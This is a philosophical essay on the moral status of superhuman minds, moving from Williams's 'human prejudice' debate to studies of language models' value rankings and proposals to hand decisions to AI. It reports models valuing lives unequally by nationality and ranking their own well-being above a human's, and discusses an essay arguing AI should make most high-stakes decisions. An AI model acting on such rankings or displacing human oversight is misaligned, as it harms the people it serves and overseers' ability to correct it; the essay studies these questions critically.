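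Equal status therefore protects humans less than it seems to. Humans could still object that everyone has a right to a fair share, or that help should go first to whoever is worst off, which would be the human with nothing. They can make these objections because the digital mind has stronger interests but not higher status. If it also had higher status, its supporters could say that humans had a weaker right to a fair share.

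McMahan supposes that supra-persons would live much longer than we do and be capable of much greater well-being, so someone who agrees that it would take 2,000 human lives to justify killing one supra-person may be thinking about how much it would lose rather than its status. But we do not usually think it less wrong to murder a man of eighty than a woman of twenty, although she has many more years to lose. If greater losses do not make some humans more inviolable than others, it is unclear why they should make supra-persons more inviolable than humans.

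### Williams on the human prejudice

Most of these arguments look for some capacity that makes a being matter. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, doubts that we need one. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how well they reason. For Williams, "It's a human being" is reason enough. He means that human beings are more important *to us*, and he rejects the idea of a cosmic point of view from which we would rank above other creatures.

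Peter Singer and others call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams answers that racists, when challenged, have rarely stopped at "he's black" and have gone on to rationalize their views with false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans usually give no reason beyond the fact that someone is human. Williams admits that this difference does not prove they are unprejudiced.

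Singer would base decisions about killing on each individual's capacities, such as self-awareness. Williams asks why self-awareness should matter if being human does not. If it matters because we value it, then being human matters too, since we also value human beings. If it matters because the world is better for containing self-aware creatures, he thinks we have returned to ranking creatures by their cosmic importance. Insects are at least as remarkable a product of evolution as we are, but nobody thinks this gives them a right to our crops.

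Williams then considers the impartial observer that some utilitarians imagine, who knows about all suffering and cares about it equally. He thinks that anyone who took on all this suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable. If we guided our actions by such an experience, he says, "we would annihilate the planet, if we could".

### The benevolent aliens

Humans have never had to justify themselves to another species, because none can ask them to. Williams imagines aliens who could. If hostile aliens arrive and want to eat us, we should defend ourselves, and he thinks it would be crazy to stop and debate their rights. Other cases are harder. The aliens might be kind and want to live with us rather closely, but be so disgusting that we could never get used to them. Or they might be reasonable, benevolent and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned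 from experience that too much loyalty to one's own species leads to conflict, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture.

Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending its identity against a larger group. He acknowledges that such loyalty can be ugly, but it is an ethical idea that people can argue for.

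In the final version, the aliens know our history and conclude that we will never improve and that this part of the universe will be better once they remove us. Williams does not claim that wise and benevolent aliens would have to think this. But if they did, the collaborators might have no answer, because they have already agreed to set aside any preference for humans as a prejudice, and their reluctance to disappear might be part of that prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

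### Replies from Singer and Savulescu

Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu have replied to Williams. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, describes their objections and defends Williams against them. Savulescu replied in a 2010 chapter subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", arguing that we would have duties to radically enhanced beings.

Both critics object that Williams's observer notices only suffering. Suppose life on Earth contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. An observer who counted only the suffering would want to end that life, but one who counted both would find a balance of 20 in favour of keeping it. This is a good answer to the claim that impartial concern leads to annihilation, but a weaker answer to the example of the aliens. If they could replace us with creatures whose lives had a balance of 200, an observer who cared only about the total would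 still want us replaced. To object, a utilitarian would have to point to other harms, such as the fear and violence of removing us, and Williams's aliens might be skilful enough to avoid these.

Savulescu also argues that the difference between racism and the human prejudice is accidental. Racists could have said "he's one of us" and offered no further reason, as defenders of humanity do. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that an attitude can be deep even if other people might have lacked it. That is a fair account of what Williams meant, but Savulescu's example still matters, because a racist who honestly gave no further reason would be no better than one who invented some. So the absence of a further reason cannot be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable, and its defenders need to explain what does.

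Savulescu's other main reply is that people can object to suffering, or value self-awareness, without believing in any cosmic order. According to Grau, Williams could accept this from someone who simply holds those values, and would add only that they have no firmer foundation than a concern for humanity. Patrone also defends Williams in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013), and considers Savulescu's attack the most thorough. The disagreement depends on whether suffering is bad regardless of what anyone cares about, which is again the dispute between moral realists and their opponents.

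We could resist Williams's aliens without thinking that we matter more than they do, even though they seem to force a choice between valuing humans above everything and agreeing to disappear. In the discussion below Schwitzgebel's post, one commenter argues that we could destroy superhuman machines if they threatened us, as we kill dangerous wolves. Another answers that self-defence is separate from status, since you may fight back against a murderer who has full human status. Similarly, a family can refuse to give up its home to a larger and happier family without claiming to be more important. The couple could accept that a superhuman mind mattered more than they did and still keep their house.

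Loyalty to humans has limits too. A mother may spend her money on her own children when other children need it more, but she may not steal another child's medicine. Grau defends Williams but says that valuing humanity leaves open whether some nonhuman might have a status equal to or higher than ours. Williams himself allows that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways people treat animals, and many humans would side with his aliens if they came only to close the factory farms.

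## AI systems as judges of human worth

Williams's aliens are imaginary, but people can already ask an AI system whose lives matter more. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further to give the kinds of answers the developers want. The models' judgements are therefore poor evidence of how human lives look from a standpoint beyond ours, though they are better evidence of how an artificial judge acquires its values and how hard those values are to identify.

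### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The question was "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times and put the options in both orders. "Prefer" here means only that a model chooses one option more often than the other.

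They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would account for the choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If they differ by 1 and each variance is ½, it is Φ(1), or about 84 percent. Utilities of this kind fitted the larger models' choices well. The largest models rarely went in circles, by choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. This happened in less than 1 percent of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

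To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, *N*, and fitted a utility curve for each country, *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and *b* is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The same model valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives, and it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, gives GPT-4o's full ranking of nationalities, from Nigerians at the top to Americans at the bottom, with one Nigerian life equal to roughly twenty American lives.

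These rates are very sensitive to the curve. If the gap between the two countries were half as large, 1.15 instead of 2.3, the rate would fall from ten lives to about three. If the gap stayed the same but *a* were ½, the rate would rise to a hundred. When *a* is small, a model's choices hardly depend on how many people are saved, so the model can look extremely biased against a nationality when it is merely insensitive to numbers.

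### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the answers depended on wording. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions in the middle of unrelated programming tasks. The utilities remained closely correlated across these changes.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) instead let the model say that it was indifferent, and the main findings failed to replicate. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that a model with no preference tends to pick "A" every time or "B" every time, and that averaging over both orders turns this into an even split. A completely indifferent model should therefore have produced a rate of one to one.

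Both results could be right. A woman choosing which of two strangers to rescue might say it made no difference, yet pick the one from her own town slightly more often over a thousand such choices. But a slight preference is very different from being willing to let ten people die to save one.

The question put to the models was also ambiguous, since it could mean "Whom would you save?" or "Which piece of news would you rather hear?" A reader reran part of the experiment with the published code, rewording each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved. GPT-4o's preferences between religions and nationalities became much weaker but did not disappear. One of the original researchers has said that the rates come much closer to one to one when models reason before answering.

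*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) varied the task instead of the wording. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. However, a high correlation is easy to get when outcomes differ as much as nuclear war and a small gift of money. Among the outcomes about human lives in different regions, the correlation between the two most dissimilar settings averaged only 0.71 across the models, and for one model it was 0.42.

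Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings varied with the setting. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog setting and for none in the other three settings.

Trhlik and colleagues compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across five settings, and for a typical pair the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate of ten American lives was not necessarily wrong by that factor, because the researchers divided one utility by another and did not ask how many lives of one kind would match one life of another. The largest and smallest of five ratios would also differ somewhat by chance alone. The average shift between two settings was a factor of 1.55.

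Paraphrasing changed the answers much less than changing the setting did. In a related test, models compared countries on matters such as culture and democracy. One model's answers differed significantly in 37 percent of the comparisons between settings, but in only 10 percent of the tests with paraphrases. Mazeika and colleagues were therefore largely right that answers stay the same under small changes of wording, but they do not reliably stay the same when the task changes. A model might judge a couple's marriage differently in a private chat with them than in a magazine column.

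Newer models also seem to weigh lives unequally. The pseudonymous writer Arctotherium (2025) reran the experiment and reports that most models valued the lives of men, white people and immigration officers less than other lives, and that only xAI's Grok treated people equally. The rerun used a similar method, so the same doubts apply to the size of these differences.

### Ranking an outcome and working for it

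People worry about these rankings partly because a model might act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that the models' choices were consistent enough that utilities fitted to some of them predicted 94.4 percent of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a nationality the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

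| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, compared with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard, compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer", compared with "a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

An entry would win 50 percent of the time by chance, so the models apparently worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They were capable of better work, since they produced it when the prompt urged them to. This is good evidence that the rankings are not hidden goals, at least in the models tested. The last row is a partial exception, because attaching a harmful cause made the writing worse.

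A ranking can still do harm when the judge doesn't care about it, just as an indifferent examiner can fail the wrong candidates. Mazeika and colleagues also asked their models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. The rankings may therefore affect a model's advice even if they don't affect its effort.

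### Where a model's values come from

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely. They suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the models' agreement gives a moral realist little reason to think they are discovering the same truths, just as the agreement between Goldman's guru and his followers gives little reason to think the guru is right.

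The same researchers also changed a model's values on purpose. They trained a small model to answer as a representative assembly of American citizens would, using about 10,000 questions with the assembly's answers. A larger language model played the citizens, based on profiles from census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The experiment suggests that a modest amount of training can change which outcomes a model ranks higher, whether or not the new ranking is better. Anyone who defers to a model's values therefore has to answer a version of Street's question and explain why training would have led the model towards the truth.

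A model may also favour the work of language models over that of people without any developer intending it. In *AI–AI bias*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between consumer products, scientific papers or films on the basis of two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human raters did. If the machine-written descriptions were simply better, the human raters should have favoured them as strongly, but there were few raters and they may have had different tastes. If the bias extends to personal advice, a husband who used a chatbot to write his side of a quarrel would have an unfair advantage over a wife who wrote her own.

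### Taking intelligence for goodness

People may trust a capable model's moral judgement simply because it is capable. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) examine whether people infer that a more intelligent machine is also more moral. Earlier research on how people judge one another gives reasons to expect either answer. People often assume that someone with one good quality has others, and they rate those who behave immorally as less competent, even while saying that morality is irrelevant to the job. But in another study, people associated immorality with superhuman mental abilities produced by brain technology.

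Myers and Everett point out that inferring good values from intelligence may currently give roughly the right answer, because more capable models do tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. Someone who trusted a model because it was clever would therefore go wrong if a company skipped the training to save money, or if somebody undid it in a model that anyone can download. They quote the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. His question illustrates the orthogonality thesis, but Myers and Everett's warning does not depend on that thesis, only on the weaker claim that intelligence does not guarantee good values.

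### What humanity would want if it knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superhuman machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act on that. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He preferred it to having programmers write down the machine's values, since they would probably leave something out. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a machine that understood what Fred wanted would give him box B.

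"Coherent" means that the machine should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. This distinguishes the proposal from Railton's ideal advisor, who speaks for one person. The machine would have less to do if people still disagreed after learning everything relevant. The sisters in Darwin's bee example and a human family could learn all the same facts and still want different things. Humans have more in common with one another than with bees, but nobody knows how much of their disagreement would remain if they all knew the same facts.

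Fred's case is easy because he already wants the diamond. It is much harder to say whether he would want children after another thousand years of thought, and the answer might depend on which arguments he heard first. The machine would have to choose one of these imagined versions of Fred, and nobody, including Fred, could check whether it had chosen well.

### Handing over the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous author wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, which published it as a personal guest post. The essay argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. It adds that they could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to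 manage very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to revise their values in response to moral arguments, so that they do not make today's moral errors permanent.

The case depends heavily on how much is at stake in getting ethics right. Suppose a world contains 100 people, each with a well-being of 5. According to one theory, a world's value is the total well-being in it, so this world has a value of 500. According to another, each life contributes its well-being minus some threshold, say 10, so each of these lives counts as −5 and the world has a value of −500. A civilization that filled the galaxy with such lives would have done something very good if the first theory is right, and very bad if the second is.

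Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than 10 percent of the value of the best world, and that a world run as people run it now would have less than 10 percent of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, our present course is then worth less than 1, so a 2 percent chance of the best world and a 98 percent chance of a worthless one would be better than keeping control. But if failure were worth −10 instead of 0, the same gamble would average −7.8, so the conclusion also depends on how bad failure could be.

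The essay recommends handing decisions to AI systems only if there is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims. The systems should also be good at philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons, consistent in their preferences, intelligent enough for those decisions, and already successful in less important roles, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current systems have inconsistent preferences, and the results of Trhlik and colleagues support this.

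Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. A company's accounts show whether a system can make money, but not whether it can judge which lives are worth creating. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, which assumes that philosophers are able to judge this.

In one compromise, humans would keep control of the resources near Earth and the decisions they care about most, while AI systems would decide what to do with distant parts of space. The couple could then ignore an AI system's judgment of their marriage, even if that system governed another galaxy. Bentham's Bulldog also compares the hand-off to electing representatives. But unlike voters, who can remove a representative who disappoints them, people who had handed over the legal system might have no way to take it back.

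### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants its AI model Claude to have. The constitution allows that Claude may come to see further than humans in ethics. If so, Anthropic hopes Claude will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help people see further too.

The constitution asks Claude to keep a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour rather than act on its own moral discoveries. If Claude reaches a conclusion in serious conflict with values that most people share, it should suspect its reasoning. For now, the constitution also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its wider ethical judgement. Bentham's Bulldog approves of the constitution's language on aiming at the true morality if there is one, but the document stops well short of handing moral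 decisions over to Claude.

This policy would slow reform if the model were right. Suppose a model in 1379 had correctly concluded that it was wrong to put pigs on trial. Under this policy, it could have argued with the court but not released the pigs, and reform would have come only as fast as people could be convinced. The policy makes more sense if a model's unusual moral conclusions are more likely to be errors than discoveries, and nobody yet has a good way to tell the two apart. It also relies on people being able to recognize the model's good arguments.

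### Wei Dai on philosophy and persuasion

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that people could do this. He notes that humans have a record of philosophical progress, while AI systems have no comparable record. He would reconsider if that changed, but he would also want some assurance that a system was doing correct philosophy and not merely getting better at persuading people, which he fears will happen by default.

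Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters cannot tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound, as the persuasion experiments suggest, the training rewards both equally. Philosophers have no proof checker like Lean to catch the mistakes, and the mistakes may not become apparent with time either.

If a superhuman philosopher persuaded people of something false, there might be no human critics of similar ability to find the mistake. Brilliant human philosophers may also persuade people of something false, but their peers can usually find the weak step in the argument, sometimes after many years.

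Researchers could measure part of the problem with a simple experiment in which a model argues for a moral claim to one group of readers and, with equal effort, against it to another. If 80 percent of each group ended up convinced, the readers' conviction would be no evidence of whether the claim is true. If the case for the claim convinced 80 percent and the case against it only 20 percent, the readers would at least be responding to something besides the model's skill, which might be the truth or a prejudice they already had.

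Dai also thinks that what is right may depend partly on who is asking. If so, AI systems might reach different moral conclusions from ours without being mistaken, and we would have reason to follow our own.

### Humans who serve ants

If humans cannot safely defer to a greater mind, they might try to make it serve human ends instead. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer questions whether this would work even if the mind obeyed perfectly. We cannot give examples of options that no human could imagine, so he supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them. The humans describe the results in short memoirs.

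In the first memoir, the humans skillfully build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, but they never study disease, because the ants have no concept of it. When an infection destroys the colonies, the humans have no idea what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and want the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants.

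Other memoirs describe restrictions meant to prevent such disasters. Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where food is, but cannot explain a fungus. If humans may take only actions that an ant would recognize, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but cannot use an antifungal drug. In another memoir, the humans may do anything except change the anthill, which is sacred. They fill many planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, and never ask whether the ants might have liked to live elsewhere in slightly different anthills.

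The last memoir closely resembles Yudkowsky's proposal. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides they would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster, and the humans build the spaceships. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. Sobel had a similar worry about ideal advisors.

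Conitzer thinks moral realists have more reason than others to trust a superintelligent machine, but he notes that what is right might not suit us. It might be right, for example, to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with lizards. He suggests that aligning a superintelligent machine really well might require solving every problem in philosophy, though he does not think people should give up on partial solutions.

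The comparison with ants probably makes our position look worse than it is. Unlike an ant, a person can ask what a drug does and agree to take it without understanding how it works, as patients routinely do. We could allow a greater mind to use methods we don't understand as long as we could understand and accept the results. This condition would permit the antifungal drug. It would also rule out the anteater farms, provided that the mind had to describe all the results and not only the number of anteaters killed.

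Conitzer considers whether superintelligent machines might be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could still contribute to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He is not convinced, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. But physicists do have an accurate theory of quantum mechanics, whereas ants have no theory of a fungus. Like the physicists, the couple might never follow all of a superhuman mind's reasoning about their marriage, but they could ask it what their lives would be like if they separated, and tell it whether they would want to live that way.
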